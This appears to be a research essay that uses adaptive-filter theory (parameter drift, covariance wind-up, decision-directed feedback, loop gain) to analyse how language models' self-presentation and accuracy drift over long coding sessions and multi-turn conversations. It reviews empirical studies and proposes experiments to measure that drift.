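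Regular readings with only one appliance running would have prevented this. Engineers call this requirement persistent excitation: the data must keep carrying information about every component of the estimate. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, state it in terms of the matrix xxᵀ, which records the direction that one input x tests. The sum of these matrices over any interval of a set length must be positive definite, so that every combination of weights affects some prediction in the interval. A constant input can determine only one parameter, and a sum of m sine waves can determine 2m.

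Hovd and Bitmead simulated a system with two unknown parameters, a and b, whose response to a constant input of 1 settles at b/(1 + a). The true values were both 0.7, which gives a response of 0.41, but a = 0 and b = 0.41 give the same response. The estimates of a and b quickly reached a pair that gave the right response. Measurement noise then moved them along the line of pairs that give this response.

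### Slow escape and sudden bursts

Drift of this kind doesn't depend on rounding. *Parameter drift in LMS adaptive filters* (Sethares, Lawrence and colleagues, 1986) showed that LMS estimates can slowly grow without limit even when the inputs, outputs and prediction errors all stay bounded. Fading excitation causes this drift, and a small gain doesn't prevent it.

A filter with one weight illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the true weight is 0, the sensor always reads 0.1 too high, and the input at step n is 1/√n. As the input weakens, the weight needed to account for the constant 0.1 grows. With a gain of 0.5, the estimated weight grows as roughly 0.05√n. It reaches 5 after 10,000 steps and 50 after a million, while the prediction error stays near 0.05.

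Engineers at Bell Laboratories encountered a related problem in equalisers, filters that undo the distortion of a transmission channel. In *An algorithm for the stable operation of a digitally-implemented fractionally-spaced adaptive equalizer*, Gitlin, Meadors and Weinstein (1982) explained that many sets of weights give nearly equal error in a fractionally spaced equaliser, and that the usual correction rule generally makes it unstable in the long term.

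Drift becomes dangerous when a controller acts on the estimates. As Hovd and Bitmead describe it, the estimates wander harmlessly until they imply that the system is almost impossible to control. The controller then makes violent corrections, which disturb the system but also produce informative data. The estimates return to reasonable values, and the drift starts again. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) found such bursts in several well-known algorithms and proposed input signals with richer spectra as a remedy. Espana and Praly (1993) qualify the explanation that poor excitation causes the bursts, and relate intermittent bursts to chaotic dynamics.

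### Leakage and its price

A common way to stop the drift is leakage, which pulls the weights a small fraction r of the way towards a reference value at every step:

w ← w + μex − r(w − reference)

With a reference of zero and r = 0.01, the gap between the heater's estimate and the fan's stops growing at 0.1 kilowatts. The estimates settle at about 1.00 and 0.90. But the predicted total is 1.91, so the prediction error has risen from 0.005 to 0.09. The filter would settle at the same estimates if the heater really used 1.5 kilowatts and the fan 0.5, because leakage keeps the untested part of the estimate near the reference even when the reference is wrong.

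Sethares and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between errors in the parameters and errors in the predictions, and suggest a modified leakage to avoid it. Hovd and Bitmead's version applies leakage only in directions that the data don't test. For the two appliances, it would limit the gap to 0.1 and leave the predicted total at 2.005. Hovd and Bitmead tested the method on a controller with five unknown parameters and a reference signal rich enough to determine four. Over two million samples, the estimates drifted only without leakage, but the controller performed similarly in both cases, so its performance alone would not have revealed the drift.

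### Wind-up in recursive least squares

RLS has a different weakness, which engineers call covariance wind-up. At every step it takes the matrix P, its record of uncertainty, subtracts a term for the direction that the input has just tested, and divides the result by λ. In an untested direction RLS subtracts nothing, so the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1/λ per step, or about 7.5 over 100 steps when λ = 0.98. The estimate in that direction doesn't move, but the gain for the next informative sample rises.

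The table covers one direction in which the input is either 1 or absent. Before the gap, RLS has settled at its usual gain of 0.02. The last column is for a Kalman filter tuned to the same starting gain.

| Steps without information | Growth of uncertainty in RLS | Next gain, RLS | Next gain, Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 57 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
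| 500 | 24,000 | 0.998 | 0.18 |

If noise makes a reading 3 units too high, RLS normally moves its estimate by 0.06. After 500 steps without information, the same error moves the estimate by almost 3. *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* (2025) warns that wind-up makes the method much less robust to noise. The Kalman filter also responds more strongly after a gap, as it should, because the target may have moved. But its uncertainty grows only by a fixed amount per step.

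Johnstone, Johnson and colleagues proved in *Exponential convergence of recursive least squares with exponential forgetting factor* that RLS with forgetting converges exponentially if the input is persistently exciting, and that this condition is virtually necessary. Wind-up depends on how the filter forgets. *SIFt-RLS* forgets only in the directions that the current data test, which keeps P within known limits and leaves untested parameters unchanged. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) gives an example without persistent excitation in which P also stays bounded, though the estimate doesn't converge to the true values. LMS can't wind up, because its gain is constant.

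### The conjecture about long technical tasks

A model that spends six hours fixing a build system receives thousands of messages about files and error traces. Few of them bear on whether it claims to have preferences, how it regards the user or what it thinks it is. If the model estimates these traits from its context, the context may contain too little evidence to determine them. They could then change while the code still compiled, and no one would notice until someone asked the model a personal question.

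This is a conjecture. The two classical failures would look different in a chat. Slow drift would change the model's manner during the task, so even the first personal question would get an unusual answer. Under wind-up, the manner would stay the same during the task, but the first relevant message would change it too much. After 500 technical messages, one joke from the user might turn the model flippant, though the same joke would have had little effect after five.

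| Explanation | First personal question after a long task | Effect of a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | An unusual answer | The answers become more unusual |
| Wind-up | A normal answer, then an overreaction to new evidence | The overreaction grows |
| Return to the prior | A normal answer | None |
| Imitation of the transcript | An answer in the transcript's style | Levels off once the style is clear |
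| Dilution of the system prompt | An answer less faithful to the prompt | The answers become less faithful |

A reaction that grows with the length of the gap and shrinks again after a few relevant messages would be evidence of wind-up. The personal question may itself be evidence, because asking for a favourite presupposes that the model has one. If so, even the first answer could be an overreaction, and a researcher would have to compare questions that presuppose a preference with questions that don't.

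The architecture gives no particular reason to expect wind-up. DeltaNet's layers compute their write strength from the current token and store no equivalent of P, so nothing in the formula builds up during a gap. Ordinary attention has no explicit gain. A network would have to learn to become more responsive after a gap, which it might do because people's moods and aims change while they talk about something else.

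### Personal questions during coding sessions

*ContextEcho* comes closest to testing the conjecture. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, tools in which a model edits files and runs commands. The main comparison used one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, where each message counts as a step. The researchers copied the context at 12 positions between steps 100 and 8,800, asked each copy a personal question and then discarded the copy, so the questions couldn't affect the session or one another.

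Researchers asked 23 models from 10 organisations the same 25 questions after a real session and, as a control, after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The questions fell into five groups and included who the model was, whether it got tired, and "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every answer from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the usual Assistant manner, such as explaining that the model has no personal favourites, and a 0 meant committing to a preference without that reservation. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

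On the five questions closest to coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 points. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

The effect was concentrated in how the models talked about themselves. Across six models that drifted, the gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, 0.61 for the coding questions, and about 0.4 for preferences and experiences. The models spoke more personally but still identified themselves correctly, and the gap for questions such as "Who are you?" was only 0.09. On five factual questions, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models.

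The onset varied even within one family. This table gives the gap early in the main session for four Claude models, from 25 answers after the session and 25 after filler at each point:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
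| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The margins of error are around 0.4 points for the three models that drifted, so their small changes after step 25 mean little. Opus 4.1 may look stable partly because its score had little room to fall. Even after filler, it averaged only 0.88 out of 3 across the 12 positions.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 5 at ten evenly spaced points in all 57 sessions, as well as before and after each compaction. The gap averaged 0.17 and was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Most of these measurements used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so they couldn't have detected a change that built up over a whole session. In a more informative check with complete contexts, the gap changed by 0.01 from beginning to end, with a 95 percent interval from −0.17 to 0.18.

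The average gap depends on the judge. When five models scored the Sonnet 5 answers, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and the consensus was close to zero. But the judges agreed on which models drifted most. Among models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, both positive in all ten sessions tested. GPT-6's gap was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, and was positive in only four of the ten sessions.

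### Stability in shorter coding conversations

Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant end of their axis throughout coding conversations of up to 15 turns. Three of the Claude models had changed by step 25, and Sonnet 4.5 by step 1, so the short length of those conversations may not explain why the models drifted so little.

A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models replied to coding requests, while *ContextEcho* interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself. A change in how a model describes itself needn't show up in a reply about a spreadsheet formula. The transcripts also differed. Lu and colleagues' models read their own earlier replies, but most models in *ContextEcho* read another model's.

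Two models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations and had a gap of −0.03 in the long session. Qwen 3 32B was also stable in the short conversations, but its gap was positive in all 57 sessions and averaged 0.47. *ContextEcho* tried to undo this drift by pushing Qwen's activations back along the Assistant Axis. The activations moved as intended, but the score for its answers fell by 0.24 points. At least for this model, activations near the Assistant end of the axis don't guarantee that it will talk about itself as the Assistant usually does.

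### Imitation, dilution and unusual questions

Imitation of the session's style is the strongest rival explanation. The models may have picked up the direct, first-person manner of the assistant in the transcript. They can't simply have learned to be terse, because when asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Claude models typically wrote two to eight times as much after the main session as after filler. Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions had the same effect as the real history to within 0.02 points. In the same model, drift was about twice as large after Claude Code transcripts as after Codex CLI transcripts. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if each model copied the voice it had been reading.

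If imitation causes the drift, the conjecture's premise that a coding session does not test manner is wrong. The session contains thousands of examples of how an assistant talks, so it tests manner at almost every step. The quick rise and early plateau then look like ordinary tracking with a high gain rather than a failure caused by missing data.

Dilution of the system prompt is harder to assess. The filler was as long as the real text, so dilution that depends on length alone can't explain the gap. Real content might still dilute the prompt more than filler does. But instructions at the start of the context kept much of their effect: when the researchers put a reminder of the Assistant's identity in the system prompt, the four Claude models scored between 2.50 and 2.85, compared with 0.83 to 1.67 without it.

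Each question interrupted a coding task. The researchers introduced the questions with a request to set the task aside, which might have prompted a more personal tone. Without that request, Sonnet 4.5's gap late in the session was 1.18, about the same as with it. The factual questions interrupted the task just as abruptly and showed no gap.

None of this rules out wind-up. Meaningless filler carries no evidence about manner either, so wind-up would affect answers after filler as well as those after real sessions. Subtracting one score from the other would therefore hide it, whereas a comparison with a fresh chat would not. In the 57-session study, scores after real sessions were 0.20 points lower than after placeholder text, but 0.68 points lower than with no earlier context. If both comparisons cover the same cases, meaningless text alone lowers the score by about half a point. *ContextEcho*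 nevertheless concludes that only real sessions cause a comparable shift.

That half point could come from wind-up, from dilution, or from the strangeness of a question after pages of nonsense. Only wind-up predicts that one piece of relevant evidence will have more effect after longer filler. The quick recovery after a single reminder is weak evidence for wind-up, because a clear instruction would probably work after a short gap too.

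### Changes in what the model represents as true

Researchers can use a model's activations to check untested traits without relying on a judge's view of tone. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and trained a classifier on its activations as it read the answer. Some training questions came from a prompt that announces "opposite day" and reverses every answer, so that the classifier would find a direction that tracks truth rather than whichever answer the model is expected to give.

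They then replayed two conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy, and ends up calling itself a god. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the classifier's outputs reversed, so it labelled false answers as true. Its outputs on general science questions mostly stayed the same.

The model's answers followed the same pattern. These are the percentages it got right:

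| Questions | No earlier context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| The model's identity | 90 | 87 | 63 |
| Consciousness | 86 | 36 | – |
| Chakras | 78 | – | 0 |

The conjecture instead predicts that the subjects a conversation doesn't cover are the most likely to drift. The largest loss outside the main topic was in questions about identity after the chakra conversation, but the chatbot had declared itself a god in that conversation, so its identity had already come up. However, these conversations were far shorter than a coding session, so the results don't rule out a change that needs thousands of steps.

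The changes were also easy to reverse. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth as the model took each side, which a slowly drifting estimate would not do. Stories on similar themes had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than a lasting change of belief.

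Their results also complicate the search for hidden drift, because steering along a single direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A monitor calibrated in an empty chat could therefore report a change in the model's character when only the meaning of the direction had changed.

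## Feedback from the model's own outputs

Every reply a chatbot writes becomes part of the context for its next one. When that context contains earlier mistakes, many models repeat them or make new ones, so the loop in the fourth premise affects behaviour. Whether a deviation shrinks or grows depends on the loop gain, which is the fraction of the deviation that carries over to the next turn. In most of the conversations that researchers have measured, behaviour stabilises instead of drifting further and further. But it can stabilise in a wrong state, and the published measurements are too short or too indirect to determine a persona's loop gain.

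### A receiver that learns from its own decisions

A modem sends data as pulses with a few permitted heights, such as −3, −1, 1 and 3. A telephone line smears each pulse into its neighbours, and the receiving modem's equaliser has to undo this. At the start of a call, the sender usually transmits a training sequence that the receiver already knows. The receiver computes the error by comparing the equaliser's output with the known pulses.

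After training, the receiver no longer has the correct values to compare with its outputs. It instead rounds each output to the nearest permitted height and treats this decision as correct, which engineers call decision-directed adaptation. Suppose the sender transmits a 1 and the output is 0.8. The decision is 1, and the correction raises the output towards 1. If the output is −0.2, the decision is −1, and the correction pushes the output further from 1.

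Qureshi (1985), in *Adaptive Equalization*, explains that decision-directed equalization works in normal operation because the decisions are very likely to be correct, and that it can follow slow changes in the line. Starting without a training sequence is riskier. *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence* (1980) warns that early decisions may be so unreliable that the filter never reaches the correct settings.

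A filter with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the line adds no distortion, so the correct weight is 1, and the gain is small. If the weight starts at 0.7, a pulse of 3 gives an output of 2.1, which rounds to 3, the nearest pulse value, and a pulse of 1 gives 0.7, which rounds to 1. Every decision is right, and the weight rises to 1. If the weight starts at 0.6, a pulse of 3 gives 1.8, which rounds to 1, so the receiver decides 1 for both pulses. The weight then settles at 0.4, the best fit to those decisions. Half the decisions are wrong, and more data won't correct them. The receiver measures a mean squared error of 0.2, but the true error is 1.8.

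Papadias and Slock (1994), in *On the Decision-Directed Equalization of Constant Modulus Signals*, found several such resting points for a four-level signal and explained why a filter has difficulty escaping the wrong ones. Signals whose symbols all have the same strength are an exception, and the equaliser recovered from a bad start in simulations with them. For other signals, lengthening the filter does not solve the problem. *On the Convergence of Blind Channel Equalization* shows that false solutions remain even in an infinitely long decision-directed equaliser. *Blind adaptation of decision feedback equalizers* also stresses that a good starting point is important.

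Some receivers also use past decisions to subtract the interference that earlier pulses cause in the current one. A wrong decision then distorts the next few outputs and makes further errors more likely. Qureshi reports that on typical channels these errors come in short bursts and do little harm. Each wrong decision drops out of the filter's memory after a few symbols.

Tracking errors cause wrong decisions and wrong decisions cause tracking errors, so engineers have to calculate both together. *Performance Analysis of Decision Directed Maximum Likelihood MIMO Channel Tracking Algorithm* (2018) does this for radios with several antennas. *Innovation-Domain Decision-Directed Phase Tracking for Wiener Phase Noise in Fast Rayleigh Fading* (2026) repeats a similar calculation until the result stops changing, for a receiver that tracks the phase of a radio signal. At one signal strength, the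 result settles only if the noise variance is below about 0.12 square radians, because above that each round of errors produces more errors.

A chatbot's closest equivalents to the training sequence are post-training and any input in the conversation from outside the feedback loop, such as a user's objection or a program's output. If the user never objects, much of the evidence about how the Assistant in this conversation behaves comes from the model's own replies.

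### Loop gain

The LMS rule for persona drift, d ← d + μ(x − d), can also describe a closed loop. Here d is the model's deviation, for example in points on a scale of curtness, and x is the deviation visible in the text that each turn adds, which now depends on d. Suppose that x = bd + noise, where b is the strength with which the present deviation shows up in the new text. Substituting this gives

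d(next) = [1 − μ(1 − b)] × d + μ × noise

The expression in square brackets is the loop gain, g. The deviation at the next turn equals g times the present deviation, plus noise.

If b is 1, the new text matches the present deviation exactly, so it does not move the filter back. The loop gain is then 1 for any μ, and the deviation follows a random walk. Training that pulls replies towards the usual manner lowers b, as does a user who objects. A model that exaggerates its recent manner, or a user who joins in, can raise b above 1. The deviation then grows even with a tiny μ, whereas overshoot results from too large a step.

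The table follows a deviation of 1 point without noise.

| Loop gain | μ | b | After 1 turn | After 8 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 1.05 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 2.65 | 11.5 |

A loop gain below 1 doesn't guarantee a small deviation. If something pushes the model 0.1 points in the same direction every turn, the deviation settles at 0.1/(1 − g) points, where g is the loop gain. That is 0.2 points when g is 0.5, but 2 points when g is 0.95.

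It is hard to tell from a short conversation whether a deviation is being multiplied by 0.95 or 1.05 each turn. If each turn also adds random variation of about 1 point, the typical spread of the deviation after eight turns is 2.4 points with a factor of 0.95 and 3.4 with a factor of 1.05. After a hundred turns, the spread would have levelled off near 3.2 points with the smaller factor and reached the hundreds with the larger one.

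### How growth can end in a stable wrong state

Deviations in real behaviour can't grow forever, because a reply can only get so curt. Suppose the scale ends at 10 points. With a loop gain of 1.05, a deviation of 1 reaches the limit after 48 turns and stays there. If an objection from the user reduces it to 9, it returns to 10 three turns later. Even if the objection reduces it to 1, it returns to 10 after another 48 turns. Someone who saw only the later turns would see steady behaviour that recovers from disturbances, and might conclude that the loop was harmless.

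The loop gain could also depend on the size of the deviation. If it were below 1 for small deviations and above 1 for larger ones, the small ones would disappear while the larger ones would grow to the limit, just as the equaliser's weight rose to 1 when it started at 0.7 but fell to 0.4 when it started at 0.6.

### Models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests for feedback with a task that needs almost no reasoning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

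All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell in both large and small models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it has the same source as ordinary in-context learning, because in both cases the model produces the most likely continuation of its context.

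In this design, the experimenter breaks the loop by fixing the record so that the model's new answers can't alter it. The slope of new errors against old ones can then serve as an estimate of the loop gain. Suppose a model makes errors 2 percent of the time after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in the record adds 0.6 points to that rate. If the model then ran on its own record, its error rate e would settle at 5 percent, where e = 2 + 0.6e. With a slope of 0.9 it would settle at 20 percent, and with a slope of 1 or more it would rise until it reached some other limit.

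*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like such a limit. The researchers gave seven small open models difficult four-option science questions, after a history in which the assistant had already given the same randomly chosen wrong answer several times. If a model ignored the history, about a third of its wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. The researchers also measured the entropy of the answers over 50 attempts. Entropy is 2 bits when all four answers are equally common and 0 when the model always gives the same one.

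| Model | Wrong answers matching the planted one, 2 repeats | Same, 10 repeats | Entropy, no history | Entropy, 2 repeats | Entropy, 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

After ten repeats, an eleventh could hardly change the first three models' answers. Entropy also fell when the planted answer was right, so the feedback reinforces whatever answer the record contains, right or wrong.

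Another of their experiments comes closer to testing persona. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took sides on controversial claims, and with no conversation history they departed from their usual side less than 5 percent of the time. They switched sides in 28 percent of answers when the opposite view appeared as the assistant's own earlier reply, and in 18 percent when the user expressed it. Words attributed to the assistant can therefore influence a model's answers more than the user's words do, as we would expect if the model is estimating how the assistant behaves.

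### Whether reasoning protects against feedback

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' test. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than continue the pattern. The software also removes old reasoning from the context, which could help the models reason afresh at each turn. The models' written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, and asking them to check their answers removed only part of it.

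This protection doesn't extend to every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to the problem they were about to solve, and told them to verify each solution first. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The researchers chose problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't.

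| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The second wrong solution did not lower most models' scores any further on these problems. It did on a test of general knowledge, where GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 59 percent to 23 percent after the first wrong solution and to 13 percent after the second.

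The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A model can look up the next number without reading its earlier answers, but it has to work through a wrong solution to verify it. On an arithmetic puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. Labelling the earlier solution as incorrect did not remove the effect. Even when GPT-OSS-20B itself judged the solution to be wrong, its accuracy stayed far below normal, though the Nemotron models largely recovered in such cases.

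They also repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its own previous solution to improve, and its accuracy gradually declined over the rounds. A majority vote among independent attempts raised its accuracy, so the decline came from reading the earlier attempts and not from a lack of ability. This is direct evidence of harmful feedback, but they chose this model because wrong solutions affected it so strongly.

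A long context may also weaken a model's protection against its own mistakes. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra context shortens models' reasoning and makes them less likely to check their work. An instruction to check everything again improved the results, but it helped more without the extra context. A model might therefore resist its own mistakes early in a conversation and become more vulnerable to them later.

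### Conversations between two models

When two copies of a model talk to each other, no human corrects them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one speaker in favour and the other against. The speakers were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected style and approach more than subject.

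Debates between copies of the same model started in a shared region of this space, and then each model's debates moved towards their own region. The researchers call these regions attractor-like basins. Some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds and reached similar regions, as did debates in which both speakers had a neutral role.

Their separation score is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. That distance already includes the model's own spread, so the score can never be below 1, yet the researchers treat any score above 1 as separation. Two models with the same centre and equally scattered endpoints would score 2. Scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and four were below 2.

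When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together than the endpoints of their separate debates. The figure ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3 percent for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of this convergence may occur because two models in the same debate discuss the same points.

The researchers also calculated how far each model moved from its own endpoint towards its partner's. The averages ranged from 27 percent of the way for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67 percent for GPT-4.1 nano. Chance inflates these figures because the calculation uses the same endpoint to measure both the model's movement and the direction of its partner. If that endpoint is an outlier, almost any other run will seem to have moved towards the partner. For two models with the same centre and spread, the result would be about 50 percent even if neither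 influenced the other.

The transfer of specific habits is easier to interpret. A judging model gave Claude Haiku a score of 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for the next highest model. Other models made more such comments when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated a copy of themselves.

In debates with neutral roles, each model's stance settled at its own level. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their assigned positions, while Grok kept its strong one. Over 20 turns, this looks more like a feedback loop that settles than one that keeps making opinions more extreme.

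Drift can also grow. In 2025 Anthropic described conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, more than 90 percent of which moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had. In the scalar loop, this corresponds to b greater than 1, followed by saturation.

### Testing the claim of an equilibrium

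Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at an equilibrium instead of accumulating. In their synthetic task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. Each run lasted eight turns, and in one condition the researchers restated the original rules at turns 3 and 6. At every turn they measured D, the divergence of the model's token probabilities from those of GPT-4.1.

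They then fitted a straight line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

D(next) − D = intercept + slope × D

They interpret a negative slope as a restoring force and estimate the equilibrium as the value of D at which the line predicts no change. The line implies a loop gain of 1 + slope.

| Model | Condition | Slope | Implied loop gain | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
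| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No reminders | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No reminders | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

A negative slope is not evidence of a restoring force, because independent random values also produce one. For example, the roll after a six is 2.5 lower on average, and the roll after a one is 2.5 higher. The fitted slope is −1, although earlier rolls have no effect on later ones. For any series of independent random values, the expected slope is −1 and the line explains about half the variance in the changes. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and in two of those three the line explains 49 percent of the variance.

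The data are too few to establish that none of a turn's deviation carries over to the next, as a slope of −1 would imply. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as expected with seven pairs of successive turns, so each fit probably uses a single average run. With seven pairs, the standard error of the slope is about 0.4. Short series also bias the slope downwards. By a standard approximation, a true loop gain of 0.5 would give an average slope of around −0.85 instead of −0.5.

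The slope of −2.444 implies that each deviation changes sign and grows by 44 percent every turn, so a deviation of 1 would reach a size of about 13 after seven turns. A linear recursion is stable only if its slope is between −2 and 0. Dongre and colleagues' bound on drift makes the stricter assumption that the loop gain is between 0 and 1, and only one of the six fits satisfies it. The bound also fails for strong reminders, because it eventually requires a negative distance from equilibrium.

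In the synthetic task, the estimated equilibrium with reminders fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The rise is small compared with the scatter in the data, so it doesn't show that reminders do harm. The scale is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 is the reference model, and the paper reports that its divergence from itself is below 0.05, yet its fitted equilibrium without reminders is 1.8.

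Reminders did better in simulated customer service, where three open models played customers of a shop or an airline. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

The data show only that divergence didn't grow sharply within eight turns, even when the user kept pushing against the rules, and that reminders improved the simulated customers' replies. They don't show that anything returns a drifting model to its earlier behaviour, or that divergence would stay at the same level for a hundred turns. A loop gain of 1.05 would have multiplied an initial deviation by only about 1.5 in eight turns, and this much noise could hide that increase.

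### Perturbing one reply

An experimenter could estimate the loop gain by changing one reply and measuring the effect on later replies. The experimenter makes two copies of a conversation in which the model behaves normally, then replaces a single reply in one copy with a curter version of the same content and length, leaving an ordinary reply in the other. Both conversations continue for 20 or more turns, and judges who see only the latest exchange rate each new reply for curtness.

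Random sampling will make the two conversations differ anyway, so the experimenter should run many pairs and average the difference at each turn. If the average difference shrinks by the same fraction every turn, the loop gain is the ratio of each value to the one before it. For example, average differences of 0.50, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.26 give a loop gain of about 0.8.

This calculation has to exclude the drop from the altered reply to the next one. Suppose μ is 0.1, b is 0.5 and the altered reply is 2 points curter than normal. It shifts the model's disposition by 0.2 points, so the next reply is only 0.1 points curter than normal. Dividing 0.1 by 2 would give a loop gain of 0.05. But the later differences are 0.095, 0.090 and so on, each about 0.95 times the one before, so the true loop gain is 0.95 and the effect of the altered reply, though tiny, fades slowly.

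Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes thousands of pairs if ratings of individual replies vary by about a point. Altering ten replies in a row gives a stronger signal. In the same example, the first unaltered reply would be 0.65 points curter than normal, and the one ten turns later would be 0.39 points curter. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish slow decay from growth.

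The experiment should be run both with a fixed script of user messages and with a simulated user who responds to the model. The fixed script measures only feedback through the model's own replies, while the simulated user also brings in the user's tendency to mirror or resist changes in the model's behaviour. Comparing the two would show how much of the feedback comes through the user.

Finally, the experimenter should vary the size and direction of the change and repeat the test late in long conversations. If small changes fade while large ones grow, the loop has a threshold. If a conversation has already drifted and a change back towards normal behaviour soon fades, the model has settled in its new state, and a low loop gain measured there does not show how the model behaved while it was drifting.

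## Reminders, anchors and limits that keep behaviour stable

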